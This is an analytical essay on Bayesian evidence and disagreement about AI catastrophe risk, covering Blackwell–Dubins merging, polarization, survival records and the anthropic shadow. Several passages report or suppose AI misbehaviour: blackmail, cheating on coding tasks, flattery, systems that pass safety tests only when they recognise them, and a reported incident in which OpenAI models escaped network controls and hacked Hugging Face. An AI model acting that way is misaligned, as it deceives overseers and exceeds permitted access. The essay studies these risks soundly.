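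The simulation raises another difficulty for the post, which assumes a reasoner who knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Much human disagreement about AI concerns what follows from facts that both sides accept. Engineers can read every line of a training program and still disagree about what kind of system it will produce. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out more of the answer, but people have to rely on experiments and arguments. These can show that past observations were more or less probable under a model than its supporters assumed, which can change what those observations support.

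### Why matching models is not enough

The author concedes that some rival frameworks have predicted the history of AI more accurately than others, but replies that successful models consist of separate parts, so supporters of the rival frameworks can make their predictions match. Once the predictions match, the likelihood ratio between the frameworks is 1, and the evidence leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged.

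The statement about the likelihood ratio is correct. But the conclusion about the probability of catastrophe also requires the untested part to be independent of the parts the data tested, as the earlier example about the speed of progress showed.

The low-risk account, for instance, relies on institutions to keep AI safe. If those institutions handle a series of small AI accidents badly, a supporter of the account can say that they are bad at handling small accidents but would still prevent a large one. This revised account fits the record of accidents as well as the high-risk account does. Even so, most people would lower their estimate of how well the institutions would handle a large accident. Only someone who saw no connection between small and large accidents would have no reason to do so.

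Whether evidence is screened therefore depends on how a person connects the tested and untested parts of a model, not simply on whether the catastrophe is unprecedented. According to the post, if an AI system discovered many software flaws, one side would raise its estimate of the risk and the other would lower its own. This evidence is not screened, since it must bear on catastrophe within each side's framework.

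### Whether a theory of catastrophe should make earlier predictions

Other critics see the lack of discriminating evidence as a fault in the high-risk accounts. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this case against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that present training methods would give a superintelligent AI preferences very different from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, an AI company, and open their essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their obvious interest in the answer is a reason to check their argument carefully, but not to reject it.

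Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and say that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that demanding an example of a hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix to their book, which lists six kinds of behaviour in existing systems, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, and extreme flattery by ChatGPT. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts these behaviours, and contrast it with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviours are rare and distinctly human, so they fit a theory of human drives better.

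These two claims compare different pairs of hypotheses. Suppose the behaviours were three times as probable under alien drives as under the theory that AI is easy to make nice, and equally probable under alien and human drives. The list would then favour alien drives over easy niceness by 3 to 1, but it would not favour them over human drives. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right about the comparison they chose, even though the list would not show AI to be alien, as Barnett and colleagues say.

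Human drives would not necessarily make AI safe, either. In a reply to the essay, a commentator called S.K. points out that people with human drives have committed genocide. S.K. also argues that some AI behaviour is not very human, such as one ChatGPT model's fixation on spirals. If that is right, such behaviour helps distinguish alien from human drives, but it doesn't show how either kind would affect the risk.

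The charge of unfalsifiability can also mean either that a theory is too vague or that it differs from its rival only in what it predicts about the catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their past claims after the fact or made claims vague enough to fit anything. A vague theory becomes less probable relative to a rival that made a firm and correct prediction, as the flexible epidemic model did. If a precise theory agrees with its rival about everything before the catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the earlier evidence does not change their relative probability. The critics need to show which of these problems a particular high-risk account has.

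### Endpoints and intermediate steps

Defenders of MIRI reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is about one in 10¹⁸. Chess players cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program, yet they can be confident that it will beat them. Scientists can say more about the climate in 2100 than about the weather two months from now.

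These examples show that someone can be justifiably confident about an endpoint without knowing the path, but in each case the confidence comes from tested knowledge. Physicists have watched many atoms of the same kind decay, and chess programs have won thousands of games, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence. The chess comparison also assumes that AI and humanity will be opponents in a contest that only one can win, which is a large part of what the two camps dispute.

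Critics add that a theory of the endpoint usually makes some predictions about the path. A climate model that forecasts 2100 also forecasts 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who predicts an impact can say where the asteroid will be next month. This expectation is fair but doesn't always hold. Someone could have looked at birds and correctly concluded that flying machines were possible without being able to predict anything about the early designs. That kind of argument is much better at showing that something is possible than that it is very likely.

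There is also a problem for anyone who says both that a theory of catastrophe makes no earlier predictions and that recent events have strengthened it. If C is catastrophe and E an observation, then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Suppose a person gives catastrophe a probability of 0.5 and thinks an event E is as likely to happen as not. If seeing E would raise their estimate to 0.6, not seeing it must lower the estimate to 0.4. Their theory therefore does make a prediction that can be tested before any catastrophe, and not seeing E would count against it.

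One defence is that people can become more confident through reasoning alone, as mathematicians do when they find a proof. That is possible, but others need to be able to check the reasoning. Another defender predicted that researchers will continue to lack a clear theory of how to make AI safe. This prediction concerns the period before any catastrophe, but it does little to separate the two sides, because people who expect developers to make AI safe by trial and error don't expect a clear theory either.

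### Whether reassurance is equally untested

Some defenders of the theory that AI will kill everyone argue that testability is a relation between two theories. They say that if their theory and its denial make the same predictions up until the catastrophe, neither is more testable than the other. An opponent answered that the two are not symmetrical, because a single event could refute the claim that something will never happen, while no finite wait can refute the claim that it will happen eventually.

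The opponent is right about strict refutation, but the defenders have the better argument about comparing probabilities. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 favours neither theory, so a lack of discriminating evidence is not a reason to believe that AI is safe, nor does it justify high confidence in catastrophe. Critics need some other reason to start with a low probability of catastrophe, and MIRI's supporters need a good reason to start with a high one.

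A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that some dangerous behaviours might appear only in very capable systems, so the case for expecting them has to rest on logical and structural arguments. The reader is right that these arguments can support a conclusion before anyone observes the behaviour. For example, if a researcher can describe a strategy for deceiving the people who train an AI, a more capable AI might find it too. But this shows only that the strategy is possible, not how likely training is to produce a system that uses it.

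The two sides also disagree about how gradually the danger will arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers must solve the problem while AI is still too weak to resist them, and that the solution has to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate systems. They compare these to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but could not take over the world. They also point out that OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as the company found and fixed problems.

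That record counts against anyone who expected early models to be uncontrollable. It does little to separate the two sides, since both would expect developers to be able to correct systems too weak to resist. Systems that could sometimes resist would provide a better test. S.K. replies with a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step and fails to notice that the AI has become dangerous. The scenario shows how gradual development could go wrong, but because it is fiction, it provides no evidence about how often that would happen.

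### Good behaviour as evidence

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues also observed that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training data did not cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider friendly statements from an AI to be weak evidence, because developers trained it until it made them. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could cast suspicion on anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

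The analogy is persuasive because poisoners are rare. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner who is certain to bring cookies this week, while an ordinary coworker has a one in 20 chance of bringing them. The cookies then favour poisoning by 20 to 1, but the probability that the coworker is a poisoner is still only about one in 500,000. We trust the coworker because of what we know about coworkers in general, and the cookies add nothing to that trust. We have no similar experience with superintelligent AI, so the analogy doesn't establish whether hidden hostility is probable. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most possible goals would lead to disaster depends on how one counts goals and how likely training is to produce each one.

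S.K. adds that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so we learn little from the fact that none has tried. This is a good reply if the AI understands its position well enough to wait. A hostile but careless system would probably have given itself away, so the lack of such incidents is evidence against systems of that kind. Anyone who explains the good behaviour of weak systems as patience has to assume that they can conceal their aims consistently across millions of conversations. That assumption becomes more plausible as systems grow more capable, so the same good behaviour is then weaker evidence of safety.

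Safety tests raise the same problem. Suppose a safe system passes a test with probability 0.98, and a system that behaves well only when tested passes with probability 0.90. One pass favours safety by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. A failure is much more informative, because its probability is 0.02 for the safe system and 0.10 for the other, which is 5 to 1 against safety.

If the tests were independent, their small ratios would multiply, so ten passes would favour safety by 2.3 to 1 and 100 passes by about 5,000 to 1. But a system that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Suppose that after one pass, each further pass has probability 0.995 for the safe system and 0.99 for the other. Ten passes then favour safety by only about 1.14 to 1.

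Passing is still strong evidence that a system does not misbehave openly. If an openly misbehaving system would pass with probability 0.2, a single pass favours safety over open misbehaviour by 4.9 to 1. Good test results can therefore rule out many dangerous systems while leaving the one that is hardest to detect almost as plausible as before.

### The missing reference class

If evidence about current AI does not settle the risk, forecasters can ask how often similar events have happened. They call the set of similar events a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable class exists for human extinction from AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed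 many people. In their view, we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They accept that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event has a uniquely correct reference class, and that a reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Their example is asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. If impacts of a certain size happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them six times rarer, an impact a million times as energetic would happen about once in 47,000 years. Physics also helps estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

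For AI, the unknowns include technological progress and government policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than those about asteroids, and note that the estimates do not address loss of control.

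This is a strong objection to treating any single figure as a measurement. It applies equally to low and high figures, because an estimate of 0.01% has no better reference class than an estimate of 10%. It also undermines the common argument that AI is probably safe because earlier technologies did not wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. This selection effect may be a reason to distrust the estimates, but it isn't evidence about AI itself.

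The objection does not show that present-day evidence is irrelevant. Comparing two hypotheses requires only the probability of an observation under each, and a theory can supply those probabilities without data on past catastrophes. Some parts of the problem also have better reference classes than the whole. For example, other dangerous industries provide evidence about how companies respond to accidents, but little about the aims of a superintelligent system.

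Evidence about some parts can then limit the overall estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and we estimate from the evidence that the first has a probability of 0.8 and the second, given the first, has a probability of 0.5. Even if we know nothing about the third, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.4, though it could be as low as 0.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts as an academic exercise but object to their use in public policy, because they think a government needs a justification it can explain to the public before it imposes burdensome restrictions. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. He is more willing to use expert judgement, which he thinks may be the best evidence available, but he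 argues that policymakers should also use descriptions of uncertainty that do not require a probability.

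## Whether more data brings disagreeing reasoners together

Many Bayesians have hoped that enough shared evidence will overwhelm any difference between people's starting opinions. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, collect statements of this hope and argue against it. They quote Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, adds the condition that the people are "not too opinionated".

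In simple cases, more data does bring disagreeing reasoners together. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%, but they agree on how probable each observation is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. After 10 bits of evidence in favour, the doubter's estimate rises to 91%. After 20 bits it is 99.99%, and the two estimates differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Their odds still differ by the original factor of 9,801, because each observation multiplied both by the same number, but this no longer matters because both people are nearly certain.

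### What Blackwell and Dubins proved

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem about the merging of opinions, which does not require people to agree on likelihoods. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P(A) = 0 for every event A with Q(A) = 0, so that the first person rules out every event the second rules out. If the converse also holds, the two people "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*.

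After n shared observations, the two people have updated to Pₙ and Qₙ. The distance between them is their largest disagreement about any event:

d(Pₙ, Qₙ) = sup |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)|, taken over all events A

If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then

P(d(Pₙ, Qₙ) → 0 as n → ∞) = 1

In words, the first person is certain that the two sets of forecasts will eventually become arbitrarily close. If the condition holds in both directions, the second person is certain of this too. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* stresses that these forecasts cover the entire future, not just the next observation.

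The condition is easy to break, because it applies even to events that can't be confirmed or ruled out with a finite number of observations. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads half the time, and Ben is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Neither rules out any finite run of tosses, but each rules out the other's long-run share of heads. However many tosses they see, Ann will give the next toss a 0.5 probability of heads and Ben will give it 0.6.

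Suppose Ann gives Ben's figure one chance in a million. If Ben is right, each toss provides about 0.029 bits of evidence in his favour on average, so Ann needs nearly 700 tosses to reach even odds. They can also come to agree on a wrong figure. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, Ann will still come to agree with Ben's 60%.

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when the condition holds only in part. They split P into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part with weight 1 − δ that lies on outcomes with probability zero under Q. If the evidence would eventually settle every event in question, the first person must give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to the distance rising to 1, its maximum. For Ann, δ is one in a million, so she is almost certain that she and Ben will never agree, while Ben is certain that they will. The distance can reach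 1 even though their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.1, because Ann will become almost certain that the long-run share is one half, which Ben thinks impossible.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. It also does not measure how far apart people's opinions are in any ordinary sense. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfy it, but probabilities of one in a million and 0 do not.

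### Agreement that comes too late

Merging concerns forecasts of observations, so it need not bring agreement about causes that make no observable difference. Supporters of the rival models of exercise and mood, for instance, make the same forecasts of passive data from the start, yet they can disagree forever about what an exercise programme would do.

The theorem also gives no bound on how long merging will take. If Ann had given Ben's figure one chance in a trillion instead of one in a million, she would have needed twice as many tosses, and her starting probability could be arbitrarily small.

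For an event that happens only once, forecasts may be certain to converge but do so too late to be useful. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything they will observe over the next 29 years and disagree only about whether a new technology will cause a catastrophe in year 30. One gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.02. Neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, so the theorem applies and their forecasts will merge. But the distance between their forecasts stays at 0.58 for 29 years and falls to zero only in year 30, when they find out whether the catastrophe happened.

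This example also helps assess a claim in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, the February 2026 post that says evidence cannot settle the risk from AI. A footnote cites Nielsen and Stewart to show that two frameworks could polarize permanently if each gave the other's central mechanism a probability of zero. But the post represents frameworks by Solomonoff priors, which give every computable model some positive weight, whichever programming language is used. If translating between two frameworks' languages takes at most t bits, each framework gives any record at least about 2⁻ᵗ times the probability that the other gives it. The frameworks are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to each other, so a reasoner using either one should expect to merge with a reasoner using the other.

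The same inequality means that their total logarithmic scores can never differ by more than about t bits, so the post is wrong to suggest that its ideal reasoners could disagree forever about what they will observe. But the catastrophe in year 30 would separate the two forecasters' scores by only 4.9 bits, so the reasoners could still disagree about the one forecast that matters most.

### Shared evidence that pushes people apart

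With a finite amount of evidence, people can also move further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates, two from each party:

| Candidate | First expert, before | Second expert, before | First expert, after | Second expert, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1, candidate 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Party 1, candidate 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
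| Party 2, candidate 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Party 2, candidate 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

They then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. The first expert's probability that Party 1 will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and the second's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Both changes are reasonable, because the first expert thinks Party 1 has picked its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has picked its stronger one.

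The likelihood ratio for "Party 1 wins" over "Party 2 wins" is 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.4 for the second. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence moves two people's estimates further apart exactly when the person with the lower estimate has a ratio below 1 and the person with the higher estimate has a ratio above 1. The experts agree on the likelihoods for each candidate, but they disagree about the parties because "Party 1 wins" is a broad hypothesis that covers more than one candidate, and they weight those candidates differently.

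Two experts can polarize on one question without disagreeing more overall. The distance between the two experts' full forecasts is 1/3 both before and after the primaries. In a variant with different starting figures, their views about the parties move apart while the distance between their full forecasts falls from 5/8 to 1/3.

People can even agree completely on a question and know that the next observation will divide them. Suppose one person gives an event G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Both people give a probability of 0.5 to a "match", which means heads with G true or tails with G false. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9, and if it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1.

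### Uncertainty about what the evidence means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that disagreement can survive even an endless record if people are slightly unsure what the observations mean. In their main example, the truth is either A or B, and two people watch a series of signals, each of which is either a or b. Here is a version with numbers:

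- The first person starts with a probability of 1/3 for A, and is 99% sure that about 70% of signals will be a if A is true and about 30% if B is true.
- The second person starts with a probability of 2/3 for A, and is 99% sure that the corresponding figures are about 72% and 28%.
- "About" means within half a percentage point. Each person allows a 1% chance that the signals are uninformative, in which case every percentage is equally probable.

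After 50 signals, of which 35 are a, both people are more than 99% sure of A. But after 20,000 signals with the same share of a's, the second person can tell 70% from 72%, decides that the signals are uninformative, and goes back to being about 2/3 sure of A. The first person is more than 99.9% sure of A, and more signals will not close this gap. Yet both expect about 70% of future signals to be a, so their forecasts have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved.

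Each person could also have predicted the disagreement. Before the first signal, each was about 99% sure of learning the truth and about equally sure that the other would not.

More of the same evidence can weaken a conclusion. Traces of radioactive material at three sites suggest that a country has a secret weapons programme. But if inspectors find traces everywhere they look, a faulty instrument is the more likely explanation. Two people could also agree about how often AI systems will pass a safety test and still disagree about what passing shows.

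Only some small doubts have this effect. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, however close people are to certainty about the signals, some pattern of doubt will produce lasting disagreement. In one standard family of cases, the result depends on how fast the probability of surprising frequencies falls. Agreement survives if this probability falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution, but fails if it falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, where extreme values are much more common.

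### When one event moves people in opposite directions

If two people agree on the likelihoods and the question has only two possible answers, no observation can move them in opposite directions. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises both estimates, and a ratio below 1 lowers both. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that this rules out opposite movements that would bring the estimates together as well as those that would push them apart.

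Two people's beliefs can move in opposite directions when the observation also depends on something besides the hypothesis in question. In their example, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both think white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player, because she thinks Smith is playing white. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is stronger. Alice and Bob could settle this part of their disagreement by asking who has the white pieces.

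Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a well-known experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both groups became more confident in their original views. A sensible use of evidence could produce this result, although two psychologists later wrote that none could. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, and an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. She also thinks that studies are less reliable when the experts are wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. With the likelihoods that Jern and colleagues chose, the two studies together raise her estimate to 88%. Bob's views are the mirror image of hers, and his estimate falls from 20% to 12%.

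Jern and colleagues claim only that the results do not rule out that the people in the experiment reasoned this way, not that they did. They suggest a similar explanation for a 1991 study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about the same safely contained breakdown. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents that it is unsafe. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable may be impressed that the safeguards worked, while someone who thinks a safe plant would have no breakdowns will be alarmed that one happened.

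The 2026 post claims that evidence about AI regularly has this effect, which it calls differential screening. For example, when an AI system discovers many software flaws, one camp sees evidence that capabilities are growing faster than control, and the other sees a warning that will lead governments to act. If both camps start at even odds of catastrophe, and the first has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second 1/2, the first moves to odds of 2 to 1 (67%) and the second to 1 to 2 (33%).

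This is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with the post's main argument that the likelihood ratio is the same under both frameworks and so cancels out. The two arguments are compatible only if "high risk" and "low risk" are broad hypotheses and the camps give different weights to the versions of each, as the polling experts did with the candidates.

The disagreement may also be easy to test. Suppose both camps think that, after the discovery, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if governments do nothing and 25% if they tighten the rules. The first camp gives tighter rules a probability of 1/6 and the second gives them 5/6, which produces the estimates of 67% and 33%. If governments then tighten the rules, both camps will move to 25%, and if they do nothing, both will move to 75%. The camps' estimates diverged after the discovery only because they disagreed about how governments would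 respond, which they could soon observe.

Neither camp can expect its own view to drift steadily in one direction. *Rational Polarization* notes that standard Bayesians cannot predict which way their opinions will move, because the possible rises and falls must balance. If a camp expects new data to keep raising its estimate, it should already have raised it.

### The random walk

From differential screening, the post concludes that disagreement about AI risk will follow a random walk and outlast any period that matters for policy. Let g be the gap between two camps in log-odds. Each observation changes the gap by a fixed amount c, and a share γ of observations widen it. On average, each observation narrows the gap by (1 − 2γ)c, so if γ is below one half, the expected number of observations before the camps agree is

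g / ((1 − 2γ)c)

For a gap of 13 bits and steps of one bit, this gives:

| Share of observations that widen the gap | Expected number before agreement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16 |
| 25% | 26 |
| 40% | 65 |
| 49% | 650 |

If 60% of observations widen the gap, the chance that it ever closes is only about 0.5%. In this model, the growth near γ = 1/2 is only proportional to 1 / (1 − 2γ), not superexponential as the post describes it.

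The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on γ, which the post does not estimate. It only asserts that "a substantial fraction" of observations widen the gap and gives one hypothetical example. Jern and colleagues simulated the kinds of network that allow opposite updates, using random probabilities. In between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials, the two people's beliefs moved apart in opposite directions. These figures cannot replace the missing estimate, because random networks are not real disputes and a gap can also widen when both people move the same way by different amounts. But they do suggest that different background beliefs do not usually produce opposite updates.

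The model also assumes that γ is constant. In the example about governments, once the camps had seen how governments responded, later discoveries would no longer divide them in the same way. A gap in log-odds is also a poor measure of disagreement, because the people who started at 99% and 1% stayed 13.3 bits apart even as their estimates became almost identical.

### Reactions to the break-in at Hugging Face

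A real event gives some idea of how often rival camps move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Some commentators were alarmed. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* called it the first publicly known major cyber incident that AI had started and carried out by itself. Its author suspected there had been others, and called for much stronger safeguards on models that companies use internally before release.

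Others thought the event showed little new. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Hindustan Times, in *‘Primarily a PR story’*, that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of its technology to advertise its power, as he thinks it has done since 2019. He expected language models to keep getting better at finding security flaws, and noted that defenders can use this ability too. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who said the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. In October, Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, attributed the event to poor restrictions on the agents and criticised the panic.

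None of these sceptics said the break-in had lowered their estimate of the risk. They mostly treated it as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1. If an alarmed reader's ratio is 2 and a sceptic's is 1, the gap between them widens, but only the alarmed reader's estimate changes. The commentators gave no probabilities from before and after the event, so nobody can say exactly how much their estimates changed.

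They were also partly answering different questions. Woodward's point counts against the idea that the agent was malicious, but it doesn't show that such agents are easy to contain. Someone who fears that AI will pursue its assigned goals by harmful means could accept everything he said. Stokel-Walker's own article presents the agent as evidence of how hard containment is.

Some of the disagreement was about facts that people could check. Hindustan Times thought OpenAI had probably switched off the models' guardrails, and wrote that if it had not, the greater worry would be that the company had lost control of its test environment. OpenAI reported in August that the models had been running with reduced safeguards, but also that they had exploited weaknesses in its infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels. The reduced safeguards make the break-in less surprising, even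 if normal safeguards work well. But the test environment failed too, so the sceptics' explanation covers only part of what happened.

The closest thing to the post's reassuring interpretation was the hope that the incident would prompt action. *OpenAI's Lab Leak*, whose author thinks the public backlash against AI rests largely on falsehoods, expected the incident to start a wider debate about safety. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported that two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut down those systems. Introducing a bill is weak evidence of an effective response, since Congress passes few of the bills its members introduce. Whether this one becomes law, and whether developers then comply, would be much better evidence for choosing between the two camps.

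## Survival to date and near misses as evidence

Until Congress or the developers act, the most common observation for both camps will be that another year has passed without a catastrophe. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, such a year fits a model that predicts disaster and a model that predicts safety equally well. Whether that is true depends on when the danger begins under each model.

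Suppose the danger is already present and has a constant hazard rate h, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The probability of surviving n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and estimates of the annual risk vary widely. Vice reported that the engineer Martin Hellman gave 0.1% a year as the rate at which deterrence might fail, but preferred the less well supported figure of 1%. Rethink Priorities, a research group, combined several kinds of estimate and arrived at 1.1%. Eighty years without nuclear war have these probabilities:

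| Annual hazard rate | Probability of 80 safe years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 |

The record favours 0.1% over 1% by about 2 to 1 and over 10% by about 4,200 to 1, but it hardly separates 0.1% from 0.01%. A safe history therefore helps rule out high rates but does little to distinguish among low ones. The evidence also accumulates slowly. One safe year has a likelihood ratio of 1.009 between 0.1% and 1%, which is easy to mistake for 1, so one bit of evidence takes about 77 safe years. A thousand safe years would favour the lower rate by about 8,500 to 1.

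Real hazard rates change. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the risk depends on who is in power and how tense relations are. The probability of surviving is the product of each year's chance of survival, so the record is evidence about the danger accumulated so far and not directly about the danger now. A model with a 1% risk every year gives 80 safe years a probability of 0.45, and so does a model with a 55% risk in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and none in any other year. Survival cannot separate these two models, although the first puts next year's risk at 1% and the second puts it at zero.

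### Dangers that have not begun

The post's claim is correct for a danger that lies entirely in the future. Suppose that under two models of AI, no catastrophe can happen until some system can resist its developers. After that, the yearly probability of catastrophe is 10% under one model and 0.1% under the other. Every year before such a system exists is certain to be safe under both models, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 however many such years have passed. Once the system exists, ten safe years favour the low-risk model by 2.8 to 1.

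People may not know whether the danger has begun. Suppose both models assign a 20% chance that it began ten years ago and an 80% chance that it will not begin for a long time. The probability that the last ten years would be safe is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.87 under the high-risk model and 0.998 under the low-risk one, a ratio of 1.15. More safe years before the later starting date can't push the ratio above 1.25, because the probability under the high-risk model can't fall below 0.8, the chance of a late start. Supporters of the high-risk model will instead become surer that the danger is still to come. After the ten safe years, their probability that it has already begun falls from 20% to 8%.

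The post's claim doesn't hold for someone who thinks today's systems are already dangerous, because each safe year is slight evidence against that view.

### The anthropic shadow

Another objection applies even when the danger has been present all along. Extinction leaves no observers, so anyone who checks the record will find that their species survived, however dangerous the world is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, objected on this ground to treating humanity's survival as a sign that cosmic disasters are rare. In a shorter note the same year, they considered the possibility that intelligent observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve. If so, they wrote, Earth's survival for that long would not rule out events that sterilise a typical region of space every thousand years.

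Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put the objection into a formula. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, in some period of the past, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives it. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose an eruption has a probability P of 0.5 of striking a planet like Earth, and a probability Q of 0.1 of leaving survivors if it does. Out of 200 such planets, eruptions would strike 100 and leave survivors on 10. That leaves 110 inhabited planets, and only 10 of those, or 1/11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 1/11 as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically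 based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

They use this against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. Cosmic rays have produced more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying the Earth or the Moon, but nobody would be here to notice if this had happened. They make an exception for hazards that people can estimate from other evidence. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk from passing stars by studying the Sun's neighbourhood, without relying on Earth's own history.

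Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The formula tells someone who already knows P how many eruptions survivors should expect to find. An investigator has the opposite problem, because the number of past eruptions is known and P is not. If there were k eruptions in n periods and humanity survived them all, the probability of that record is

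C(n, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k eruptions among n periods. The last factor, Qᵏ, is the same for every value of P, so it cancels out of every likelihood ratio. What remains is the formula for k heads in n tosses of a coin, and the best-supported value of P is simply the observed frequency, k/n.

An example shows what happened to the shadow. Suppose there was one eruption in 11 periods and Q is 0.1. The evidence has two components:

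| Evidence | Likelihood ratio between P = 1/11 and P = 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The middle row is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. It is real and points to a rate higher than the observed one. But frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone, so survival is much stronger evidence for a lower rate. Thomas compares leaving out the first row to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result.

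The same expression appears later in Ćirković and colleagues' paper, where they extend the model to several possible disasters and treat both the rate and the lethality of disasters as unknown. If every combination of the two starts out equally plausible, that model gives an expected disaster rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2), as for a coin of unknown bias. The disagreement is therefore about whether survivors may use the first row or must treat their survival as a given.

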